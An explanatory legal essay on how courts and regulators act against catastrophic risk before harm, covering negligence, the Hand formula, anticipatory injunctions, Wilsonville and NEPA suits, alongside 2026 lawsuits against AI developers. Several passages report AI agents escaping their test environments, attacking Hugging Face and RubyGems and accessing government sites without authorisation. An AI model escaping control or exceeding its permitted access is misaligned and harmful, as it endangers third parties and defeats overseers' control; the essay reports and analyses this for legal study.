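# Legal doctrines for acting against catastrophic technological risk before any harm occurs

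## When the law acts before harm

Several branches of law allow a court or a public official to restrict an activity because it is dangerous, before it has hurt anyone. A judge may order a factory owner to stop work, and a licensing agency may refuse to let a reactor start. These powers are exceptions, because most accident law belongs to tort, under which an injured person sues whoever caused the injury for compensation. Tort works poorly for catastrophes because, unlike in a car crash, where the driver or an insurer can usually pay, those responsible may be unable to pay and the victims may not be alive to collect. Lawyers who worry about reactor meltdowns or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore turned to the exceptions. Most of the cases are American, though English, German and European Union law sometimes differs.

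### Why courts wait for an injury

Tort law covers nearly everybody by default. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), people and companies owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Breaching that duty is negligence, but the victim has a claim only if the breach caused actual damage. Adar and Perry, in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023), call this requirement one of the most fundamental tenets of negligence law, and note that exposure to a risk, even a foreseeable and unreasonable one, does not satisfy it. The American judge Frank Easterbrook summarized the rule as "no injury, no tort" (quoted in Scheuerman's *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, 2012). For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may have to pay the state a fine, but the pedestrians have no negligence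 claim.

The traditional rationale for the rule, according to *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, a National Academies chapter from the mid-1980s, is practical. Many threats come to nothing, so a court that waits will often find no dispute left to decide, and a court that rules early has to guess. In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) make the more fundamental argument that there are no "inchoate" torts, meaning no counterpart in tort to the crime of attempt. They hold that tort law gives people recourse against those who have wronged them, and that a raised chance of falling ill is not itself the harm. They also grant that the rule is hard to explain if the purpose of tort is to deter dangerous conduct. This is a large concession for catastrophic risk, where people mainly want the law to deter.

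Adar and Perry think the rule that people cannot sue until they are injured is indefensible. It leaves the person at risk without legal recourse, while the person who created the risk goes on as before. They also consider it an indirect way to prevent harm, since it discourages carelessness only by making people pay when their carelessness causes injury. They would let people sue before injury for an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it), for punitive damages or for the value of the risk itself. Few courts go so far, but the rule has loosened somewhat. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, describe a proposed addition to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that would let people with a significantly increased risk of a serious disease recover the cost of medical monitoring. Scheuerman found courts "intractably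 divided" over suits by owners of products whose defects had not yet appeared.

Compensating people for risk alone does not remove the risk, however. *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* gives the example of a nuclear plant with a one-in-ten-million chance, over its life, of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $10,000, so each of 10,000 neighbours would receive one dollar and the reactor would keep running. The chapter presents this example mockingly, but the point holds generally, and someone who wants a danger removed needs a different kind of order from one to pay compensation.

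### Wrongs, remedies and the people who sue

Lawyers separate the cause of action, which is the legal wrong a plaintiff must prove, from the remedy, which is what the plaintiff wants the court to do about it. Damages are a remedy in money, usually for harm already done. An injunction governs future conduct, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court.

Two lawsuits from November 2026 show the difference. In the first, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists remedies, and the alleged wrongs appear below it as the numbers of two statutes. (Abatement is the removal of a nuisance by court order, or payment for its removal.) One statute is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.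 The other concerns public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. Scripps News used that term in its headline, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

The second suit comes from private plaintiffs, four nonprofits that want a court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Their pleading, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on one of the two statutes that Bonta uses, and the only remedy in its title is an injunction. Danger alone is not a cause of action, so the nonprofits have to tie the risk of disaster to a wrong that California law already recognises. Even a judge who agrees that the companies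 broke the law could still decline to order a freeze.

Who sues also matters, because a private plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute, while an attorney general sues on behalf of the public. An attorney general may also seek civil penalties, payable to the state, and can demand information before suing. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI. He complains that the company stonewalled him, but says it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The nonprofits had to build their case largely from news reports and the companies' public statements.

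A judge acts only when somebody brings a case, hears the evidence that the parties present and issues an order that binds those parties. A regulator acts under a statute, needs no plaintiff and can write one rule for a whole industry. Under a licensing system, the company must get permission first, so delay and doubt count against the company rather than against the people who fear it. The United States already licenses drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants this way. The company or its opponents can then ask a court to review the regulator's decision.

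### The Learned Hand formula

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, a vague standard that Judge Learned Hand expressed as algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned the sinking of the barge *Anna C*, which lay at a Manhattan pier in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug readjusted her mooring lines badly, she drifted off with five other barges, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in her. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

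Was the owner at fault for leaving her empty? Hand answered that it depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner owes the precaution when

B < P × L.

Suppose an attendant costs $50 a day and an unattended barge in a crowded harbour has a 1-in-100 chance each day of doing $20,000 of damage. P × L is $200, so the owner should pay for the attendant. In a quiet harbour the chance might be 1 in 1,000, which lowers P × L to $20, and the owner need not pay for one. (If the attendant would prevent only some of the accidents, the owner should compare B with the *reduction* in P × L.) Hand himself used no numbers. He observed that storms and crowding raise the danger, allowed that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and held that this owner should have had somebody aboard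 during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

The Hand formula concerns the precautions people should have taken before an accident, but the court in *Carroll Towing* applied it three years after the barge sank. If the potential loss is large enough, the formula requires expensive precautions even when the probability of harm is tiny. In theory, then, a company that risks destroying a city is plainly negligent.

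A few activities carry strict liability, which means the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. The law calls these activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and stay highly risky even when done carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. The tiger's owner or the blaster pays for injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution.

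### Why payment afterwards fails for a catastrophe

Both kinds of liability are supposed to make people careful by making them pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that this incentive weakens when people cannot pay in full. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, since either takes everything they have. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

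The gap widens with the size of the disaster. For example, a firm with $500 billion in assets might run a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $50 trillion loss.

- Expected harm: 1/1,000 × $50 trillion = $50 billion.
- The most the firm can expect to pay: 1/1,000 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

The firm would bear only 1% of the harm it should expect to cause. Under the Hand test, it should buy a $10 billion safety measure that would remove the risk, but if liability is its only motive, it will spend no more than $0.5 billion.

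Strict liability can give a firm less reason to take precautions here than negligence does. Suppose a precaution costs $0.3 billion and halves the risk. Under negligence, a firm that takes it has met its duty and owes nothing if disaster follows, so it spends $0.3 billion to avoid an expected payment of $0.5 billion. Under strict liability, it would spend $0.3 billion and still expect to pay $0.25 billion in damages. The total of $0.55 billion is more than the $0.5 billion it would expect to pay if it did nothing. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives firms of limited means stronger incentives, because proper care frees them from liability altogether. Negligence loses this advantage once the precaution costs more than the firm's expected payment, as the $10 billion measure does.

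If a $500 billion accident would bankrupt a firm, the firm has a financial reason to prevent it, but no further financial reason to stop it from growing into a $50 trillion one.

Insurance does not close the gap either. Full cover at a fair price would cost the firm in the example $50 billion, a tenth of its assets, and 99% of that premium would pay for losses that the firm would not bear if it were uninsured. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk buys no cover. Insurers may not offer such cover anyway. When Anthropic registered to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Harm of that size is uninsurable, meaning that no defendant or insurer could pay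 for it.

Even the 1% is optimistic. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" liability strikes them as unfair. Victims must also trace their injury to a particular developer, and a final judgment can take years or decades. After the worst catastrophes, there may be no working court, or nobody left to sue. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation is not feasible. It proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Writing for LawAI, a research institute, Weil concedes that liability is less effective for uninsurable risks when smaller warning accidents are unlikely.

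This strengthens the case for acting before harm occurs, but it does not settle who should act. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. When the potential harm is catastrophic, the second and third factors strongly favour regulation. The first may favour liability, because frontier AI companies understand their systems better than any official does. Industry can also capture a regulator. If forced to choose, Van der Merwe and colleagues still favour regulation, with tort law as a stopgap and a supplement.

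### Three kinds of risk

Anyone who asks a court or an official to act before harm occurs has to address how likely the harm is, and the evidence for that likelihood varies widely in quality.

Past accidents have proved some activities hazardous. Blasting is the clear example, since people can count the injuries. In his suit, Bonta argues that uncontrolled AI agents belong in this class. He alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

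Some hazards, such as a new reactor design, have a known mechanism but have never caused an accident. Engineers know how a reactor core melts and can estimate the chance of each failure that would lead to a meltdown. Opponents can then challenge each estimate.

Human extinction through AI is an example of a hazard with no precedent and a disputed probability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. There are no past cases to check such a figure against. A court can't apply the Hand formula without choosing a probability. For a loss of $50 trillion, a risk of 1 in 1,000 justifies $50 billion of precautions, while a risk of 1 in a million justifies $50 million. A judge who chooses between two experts' estimates therefore largely determines the result.

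One defendant may face all three. Within two pages, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs move from cyberattacks that have happened to bioweapons and then to "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". Proof of the cyberattacks shows that the companies' controls can fail, but not how likely extinction is. For that, the nonprofits rely on the companies' own statements.

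### The main doctrines

Five doctrines depart from ordinary negligence, and they differ in how early they let the law act. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities still normally requires an injury, while a regulator may need only evidence of risk if its statute allows that. An anticipatory injunction forbids conduct before it causes harm, but it is a remedy, so the plaintiff must also have a cause of action, such as nuisance.

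| Doctrine | Who may invoke it | What they must prove | What order can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, for comparison | An injured person | Lack of reasonable care that caused the injury | Damages |
| Anticipatory injunction | A private plaintiff with standing, or a public official | A threatened legal wrong, and serious harm that is likely, usually imminent, and beyond repair by money | An order to stop or change the activity |
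| Public nuisance | An attorney general or local government; sometimes a private plaintiff with a special injury | Unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares | Injunction or abatement |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | An injured person | An injury from an uncommon activity that stays highly risky despite reasonable care | Damages, without proof of carelessness |
| Endangerment crime | A prosecutor | Conduct, usually reckless, that put others in danger of death or serious injury | Fine or imprisonment |
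| Precautionary statute | The regulator or official whom the statute names | Evidence of risk at the level the statute sets | A ban, a refused licence or conditions on the activity |

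## Injunctions against future harm

Most injunctions follow a wrong, as when a factory owner has poisoned a stream and a judge forbids him to do it again. A plaintiff who seeks an anticipatory injunction has no past wrong to cite and must instead prove a prediction of harm. Older cases call this order *quia timet*, "because he fears", although fear alone has never been enough to get one. Judges have disagreed since the nineteenth century about how probable, imminent and severe the harm must be, and their answers matter most when a disaster is unlikely but would be enormous.

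### The English tests

In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), Fletcher, who needed clean water from the River Irwell to make paper, sought an injunction against an alkali manufacturer that was piling chemical waste on the bank upstream. Such heaps eventually ooze a liquid that would have spoiled his paper, but none had reached the river when he sued. Mr Justice Pearson held that Fletcher had to prove that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial, or almost irreparable. He dismissed the claim because the heap might not leak for years, the manufacturer could keep the liquid out of the river with care, and somebody might meanwhile discover how to make it harmless. Fletcher could sue again if the danger grew.

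That is reasonable for a slow leak that the people downstream can watch. It helps much less against a danger that gives no warning.

In *Attorney-General v Manchester Corporation* (1893), neighbours tried to stop Manchester from building a smallpox hospital, at a time when doctors disagreed about whether the disease could travel through the air. Mr Justice Chitty required "a strong case of probability" that the harm would arise, and he refused the injunction because the neighbours could not make one.

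*Redland Bricks v Morris* (1970) concerned a mandatory injunction, which in English law is a court order to do something. A brick company had dug clay beside a market garden, and the garden began to slide into the pit. A county court judge ordered the company to restore support to the land, which would have cost far more than the affected land was worth. The House of Lords, then the highest court, set the order aside. Lord Upjohn said that a plaintiff must show "a very strong probability" of grave future damage and must show that money would not be an adequate remedy. The court should also consider what the work would cost the defendant, and it must tell the defendant exactly what to do. The county court's order failed this last requirement because it did not say how the company should restore support.

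The Court of Appeal took a less strict approach in *Hooper v Rogers* (1975). A landowner had cut into a track on a steep slope below a farmhouse, and erosion would eventually undermine the house. Lord Justice Russell said that the degree of probability is "not an absolute standard", since the aim is justice between the parties in all the circumstances. He also read "imminent" to mean only that the plaintiff had not sued too early. The owner of the farmhouse received £750 in damages instead of an injunction.

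English judges now often start from *Vastint Leeds v Persons Unknown* (2018), in which the owner of a development site in Leeds feared trespassers. Mr Justice Marcus Smith drew the older cases together into a test with two stages:

1. Is there a strong possibility that the defendant will infringe the claimant's rights unless the court forbids it?
2. If that happened, would the harm be so grave and irreparable that damages would be inadequate, even if the court issued an injunction as soon as the infringement began?

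The judge granted the order. The second stage of the test is well suited to catastrophic risks, because an injunction issued after a reactor has melted down is too late to prevent the harm. But a claimant reaches that stage only by showing a strong possibility of a wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster is hard to describe as a strong possibility.

### The American tests

American state courts traditionally refuse to enjoin a planned activity as a nuisance unless the plaintiff shows with reasonable certainty that it will become one. The rule protects lawful businesses that neighbours dislike. A funeral parlour or petrol station may bother nobody if its owner runs it well, so the neighbours usually have to let it open and sue if it becomes a nuisance. William Prosser, who wrote the leading American treatise on torts, said that where the threat is "merely uncertain or contingent", the court may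 leave the plaintiff to seek a remedy afterwards.

A request for an injunction against future harm is more likely to proceed if it alleges specific facts. In an appeal summarised by the Illinois State Bar Association, neighbours sought to block a silica sand mine. The judges rejected allegations of irreparable harm that were only legal conclusions, but let the neighbours proceed on more specific, still unproven allegations about the planned mining. One was that the company's contract with the village allowed it to mine around the clock and use explosives five days a week.

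Federal courts apply more general tests. In *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute, the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view that a patent holder who wins should normally get an injunction. It held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money is inadequate, that the balance of hardships between the parties favours an order and that an order would not harm the public interest. A company that loses can therefore continue the same conduct in some cases if it pays compensation.

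*Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) set the test US federal courts use for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the case is decided. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because the noise can injure whales. The federal appeals court in California required a plaintiff with a strong legal case to show only a *possibility* of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court rejected this as too lenient. A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour granting one.

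The Court did not say how probable "likely" harm must be, though most lawyers would read the word as meaning near or above even odds. The result did not depend on the word, because the majority thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any injury to the whales. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, noted that judges had long used a sliding scale, under which a very strong legal case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm, and she did not think the Court had abolished it. Appeals courts have since split over how much of the scale survives. Some still accept a weaker legal case when the balance of hardships strongly favours the plaintiff, but they also require that harm be likely.

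Lower courts take the warning in *Winter* seriously. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted it to support the point that an order before trial is an "extraordinary remedy". The case concerned the unauthorised commercial use of people's names and likenesses.

### The Wilsonville landfill

The best-known American decision to shut down a dangerous site before a disaster is the Supreme Court of Illinois's ruling in *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc* (1981). SCA Services began burying chemical waste at Wilsonville in 1977, under a permit from the state's environmental agency. The site covered about 130 acres, 90 of them inside the village limits. The company collected toxic waste from the businesses that produced it, tested random samples and buried the drums. The village sued on 18 April 1977.

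The site lay above an abandoned coal mine. Nakamura's *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc* explains that the old tunnels were collapsing and the ground around the drums was shifting, close to groundwater and to a town with 73 wells. Most residents had piped water and used the wells for things like gardening, but at least one well supplied drinking water. The village's experts testified that the sinking ground would crack the clay and release the chemicals, some of which might burn or explode if they mixed. SCA's experts thought any sinking would be slight and that engineers could manage it.

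The trial lasted 104 days and produced a record of more than 13,000 pages. The trial judge ordered SCA to stop, to dig up all the waste it had buried and the contaminated soil, and to restore the land. SCA appealed twice and lost both times. It argued before the state supreme court that the harm was speculative. The justices replied that a court need not wait for a highly probable injury to happen before it acts, and called the landfill "an extremely hazardous undertaking at an unsuitable location". They accepted that chemical waste has to go somewhere and that SCA's service was useful, but they wanted the landfill to be in a safe place.

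The court held SCA's waste site to be both a private and a public nuisance even though the state had issued a permit for it, according to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Wilsonville, Village of v. SCA Servs., Inc*. The ruling alarmed other licensed operators, and Illinois Issues (1981) reported that the waste industry was following the case nationwide. SCA asked the court to reconsider in June, and the court refused in October.

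*Wilsonville* involved present harm as well as future harm. Villagers already faced spills, smells and dust from the trucks, which would have supported some kind of order on their own. The mechanism of the larger predicted disaster was also ordinary and partly visible, since the ground was sinking earlier than SCA had expected. State geologists later confirmed the forecast when they found that chemicals had moved out of the trenches far faster than the site's designers had predicted.

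Justice Ryan agreed with the result but objected to the fixed standard of high probability. He thought a court should require a lower probability of harm the greater the possible harm is. Otherwise, he wrote, someone could continue a potentially catastrophic activity until he had brought a whole community to "the brink of certain disaster". His opinion is not binding, because the majority found the harm highly probable and did not need his rule.

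### Weighing probability against gravity

Justice Ryan's worry is easy to put in numbers. Imagine three activities, and a judge who reads "likely" as more than 50%.

| Chance of the accident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Is the harm "likely"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | No |
| 1 in a billion | 8 billion | 8 | No |

The judge can stop the activity in the first row but not the one in the second, although the second has an expected death toll more than 1,600 times higher. This result is hard to defend if the purpose of the order is to save lives. It is also hard to reconcile with the Hand formula, under which the operator in the second row would have to take far more expensive precautions than the one in the first.

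American judges have sometimes done the multiplication openly. In *American Hospital Supply v Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant a temporary injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂.

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H₂ is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge wrongly grants it. Posner's formula compares the expected harm from each mistake. When the plaintiff's harm is uncertain, H₁ has to be an expected value too.

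Suppose a state has a 20% chance of winning its case, and another year of unrestricted work by the defendant carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $50 trillion loss. The expected harm from denying the injunction (H₁) is then $5 billion, which comes to $1 billion when multiplied by the state's 20% chance of winning. Under the formula, the judge should grant the injunction if it would cost the defendant less than $1.25 billion, since 0.8 × $1.25 billion = $1 billion. If the risk is 1 in a million, the break-even cost falls to $12.5 million. The formula therefore accounts for the gravity of the harm, but the break-even cost is proportional to a probability that may be impossible to measure.

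The third row of the table shows the problem with granting injunctions based only on the gravity of the harm. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone on Earth has a higher expected toll than the activity that a court would stop today. Almost anyone can describe a way for some technology to end the world, and no witness can honestly swear that the chance is below one in a billion. Under such a rule, a plaintiff could win just by imagining a large enough harm. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider had to answer lawsuits of roughly this kind. A defendant could use the same reasoning to argue that a ban might delay the cure for a future plague.

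Courts also have a more practical reason to be reluctant. A court that stopped a hundred activities like the one in the second row would, on average, prevent one disaster and close ninety-nine businesses that would never have hurt anyone. The million lives saved would far outweigh the harm to those businesses, but the judge would see ninety-nine ruined defendants and could rarely tell which injunction had prevented the disaster.

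The two positions are closer than they look, because Justice Ryan was not proposing to stop activities on speculation alone. In *Wilsonville* the village had proved the mine, the sinking ground and the toxicity of the waste, and the uncertainty was over how these would combine. A court could first require similar proof of a mechanism, and only then accept a lower probability for a larger harm. This would exclude most fanciful claims, but it would not settle cases in which qualified experts accept the mechanism and disagree about the odds by a factor of a thousand. In *Reserve Mining*, a dispute over asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior, federal judges did act on a risk they could not quantify, though they had a statute to rely on.

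Even under *Winter*, a plaintiff can meet the irreparable-harm requirement by showing that a smaller irreparable harm is likely, then raise the catastrophe when the judge weighs the hardships and the public interest. Nothing in the four factors prevents a judge from considering a small chance of an enormous loss at that stage.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge for a temporary injunction that would halt OpenAI's work on new models unless a third party had approved its safeguards. The motion is part of a lawsuit that he had brought on 1 June for different reasons. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, of selling ChatGPT as safe when they knew it was not. It alleges that the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable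 people to kill themselves and addicted children. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims, including public nuisance, four claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices and two of negligence.

The parties spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that Uthmeier relied on a federal law about children's privacy. The state replied that it had brought no federal claim and asked for its legal costs, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported. In September, the federal court decided that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The injunction request therefore falls under Florida's version of the test rather than *Winter*,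 which governs federal courts.

Uthmeier filed the motion less than three weeks later, in Highlands County. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists several orders Uthmeier wants besides the one on new models. OpenAI would have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, stop misrepresenting the product's safety, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. Uthmeier also objects to the chatbot's use of the first person.

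The evidence for the order on new models is mostly about AI agents that got out of control. Uthmeier cites the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health site. Walker and Lotz (2026) write in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that he also relies on a report by their own outlet, Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those examined so far are not known to have hurt anyone.

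The state also relies on statements from people in the industry. According to an Ars Technica article reposted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), it quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, as saying there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It also cites an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which support enforced slowdowns if necessary. Uthmeier's lawyers write that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". They call OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", and say that only the grace of God has kept its agents from shutting down a power grid so far.

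OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in response to the motion that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said the company would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

A Florida judge deciding the motion would ask whether the state has a substantial likelihood of success, whether irreparable harm is likely, whether money would be inadequate and whether the order serves the public interest. The state has a good argument that another intrusion would meet the harm test. OpenAI's agents have broken into other people's systems several times in a few months, and money may not adequately compensate the next victim. The argument about catastrophe is much weaker under a "likely" standard. Christiano's "meaningful risk"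 is alarming, but a risk can be meaningful at 5%, and he did not say that disaster was probable. His statement would count for a great deal under Justice Ryan's approach, especially alongside proof that the agents escape their limits.

Florida's appeal courts have in some cases presumed irreparable harm when a public body sues to enforce the law, an advantage that a private plaintiff would lack. If the judge does so here, Uthmeier will not have to prove irreparable harm, the hardest part of the forecast, but he must still show that he will probably win on a claim that covers the development of new models. That may be difficult, because his June complaint is largely about what ChatGPT does to its users. It also asks for an end to unlawful practices "in the State of Florida", which does not clearly cover a training run in another state.

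The wording of the order is another weak point, for the reason Lord Upjohn gave in *Redland Bricks*. Florida wants "third-party approved safety guardrails", but OpenAI could not tell whether it was complying or in contempt without knowing which third party was meant and what that party had to approve. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A judge could fix this by naming an evaluator and listing tests, but would then be writing technical standards for AI with little legal guidance.

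The pause in training helps both sides. OpenAI can argue that no harm is imminent, as the alkali manufacturer could in 1885, and that its engineers may solve the problem before any harm occurs. Courts tend to be wary of this argument, because a company that stops voluntarily can start again. The pause also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that a halt would be a terrible hardship, since it chose one itself. Pusateri's remark about "one company" is probably his best point on the public interest, because if the danger is a race between developers, an order against OpenAI alone would not stop the others.

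OpenAI has defeated a request for a preliminary injunction before, though on very different grounds. In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied Elon Musk's request to bar the company from business activities that he said violated antitrust and state law.

The judge in Highlands County had not ruled on Florida's motion by 13 November 2026, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In October, eight more states had sued OpenAI in courts around the country, mostly over chatbots and self-harm. Like Florida, they want an order that covers future models. Theirs would stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would find this order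 even harder to enforce than Florida's guardrails, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

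## Attempts to stop nuclear, genetic and particle experiments in court

Florida's motion has predecessors dating back to 1971. Plaintiffs who feared a disaster have asked judges to stop a nuclear test, several plutonium-powered spacecraft, a release of engineered bacteria and a particle collider. Only one of these attempts clearly succeeded. Most plaintiffs sued the federal government under an environmental statute rather than under nuisance law, because the statute let them challenge the government's study of the danger without having to prove that the danger was likely.

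### A statute that requires study

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect on 1 January 1970. Before a federal agency takes a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement, which describes the expected harm and the alternatives. An agency that is unsure whether it needs a statement can first write a shorter environmental assessment, and may stop there if it finds no significant impact.

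Under NEPA, an agency may accept a grave risk if it has described that risk honestly. Judges ask only whether officials took a "hard look" at the consequences, and they overturn a decision only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A plaintiff who fears an unlikely catastrophe can therefore win by showing that the agency never examined it, but winning only delays the project until the agency does so. The statute binds only federal agencies, so it does not reach a privately funded project that needs no federal permit.

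### The Amchitka bomb

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, planned to explode a five-megaton warhead under the Aleutian island of Amchitka, Alaska, in a test called Cannikin. The Environmental Law Reporter (1971) described opponents' fears that the blast would set off a large earthquake, send a tsunami as far as Hawaii or Japan, and leak radioactive material into the sea and air. Some environmentalists had predicted similar disasters when the AEC exploded a one-megaton device there in 1969. Time pointed out that none had occurred, but eight environmental groups still sued over the 1971 test.

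The AEC predicted in its impact statement that there would be "no significant environmental impact" from earthquakes, and it called a damaging tsunami even less likely. The plaintiffs had no rival figure. Their best evidence came from a secret review that the government had run alongside the public one, in which officials had been much more critical. Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, had written that it was "not possible at this time to assess quantitatively the probability of a tsunami". He conceded that large earthquakes near Amchitka had not caused destructive tsunamis before. But he described a theory that great earthquakes result from a build-up of smaller shocks, in which case the bomb might be enough to trigger one.

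The AEC thought that radioactive groundwater would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. Train, relying on the US Geological Survey, thought it might arrive within ten years, at perhaps 100,000 times the permitted concentration. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Justice William O. Douglas set out these discrepancies and accused the AEC of ignoring the Survey's view.

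The lawsuit to stop the Cannikin nuclear test produced seven rulings in ten weeks, which the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) describes in detail. The trial judge, George Hart, ruled for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in August without giving reasons, and cut off the plaintiffs' search for documents. The appeals court reversed him in October, holding that an impact statement must at least mention responsible scientific opinion that disagrees with the agency. Hart then released some of the secret memoranda, five days before the blast, and ruled for the AEC again. On 3 November the appeals court found a substantial question about whether the test was legal, but it said that three days were too few to work through the technical material and let the test proceed.

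The Supreme Court heard the case on the morning of Saturday 6 November. It had to decide by 12.30 p.m., when technicians had to arm the warhead, and the justices were apparently still debating half an hour before then. The Court voted four to three not to stop the test, and the majority gave no reasons. Douglas and two others would have granted an order so that the Court could decide the legal question before the explosion made a ruling pointless.

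The bomb went off that afternoon and caused no great earthquake or tsunami. The result could not settle the argument about groundwater, which concerned the following decade. The plaintiffs lost largely because time ran out, and the government caused much of the delay. It had fought to keep the memoranda secret, and the AEC had announced the date only hours before an appeal hearing. The government's lawyer then told the justices that postponing the test by even a few days would probably delay it by a year.

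### Plutonium on the launch pad

NASA's probes to the outer planets draw electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, because sunlight there is weak. In September 1989 three groups sued to stop the space shuttle from launching one of these probes, Galileo, to Jupiter. They argued that an accident could spread plutonium over a heavily populated part of Florida, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The shuttle *Challenger* had broken up during launch less than four years earlier. But in its environmental impact statement, NASA had studied accidents that might release the plutonium and concluded that delaying the launch until 1991 would make no real environmental difference.

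One of the plaintiffs' leaders promised to have people sit on the launch pad if the suit failed. The plaintiffs lost the case, *Florida Coalition for Peace and Justice v Bush*, and Galileo left for Jupiter that October. In 1990 the coalition sued to stop the launch of Ulysses, a solar probe, and lost again.

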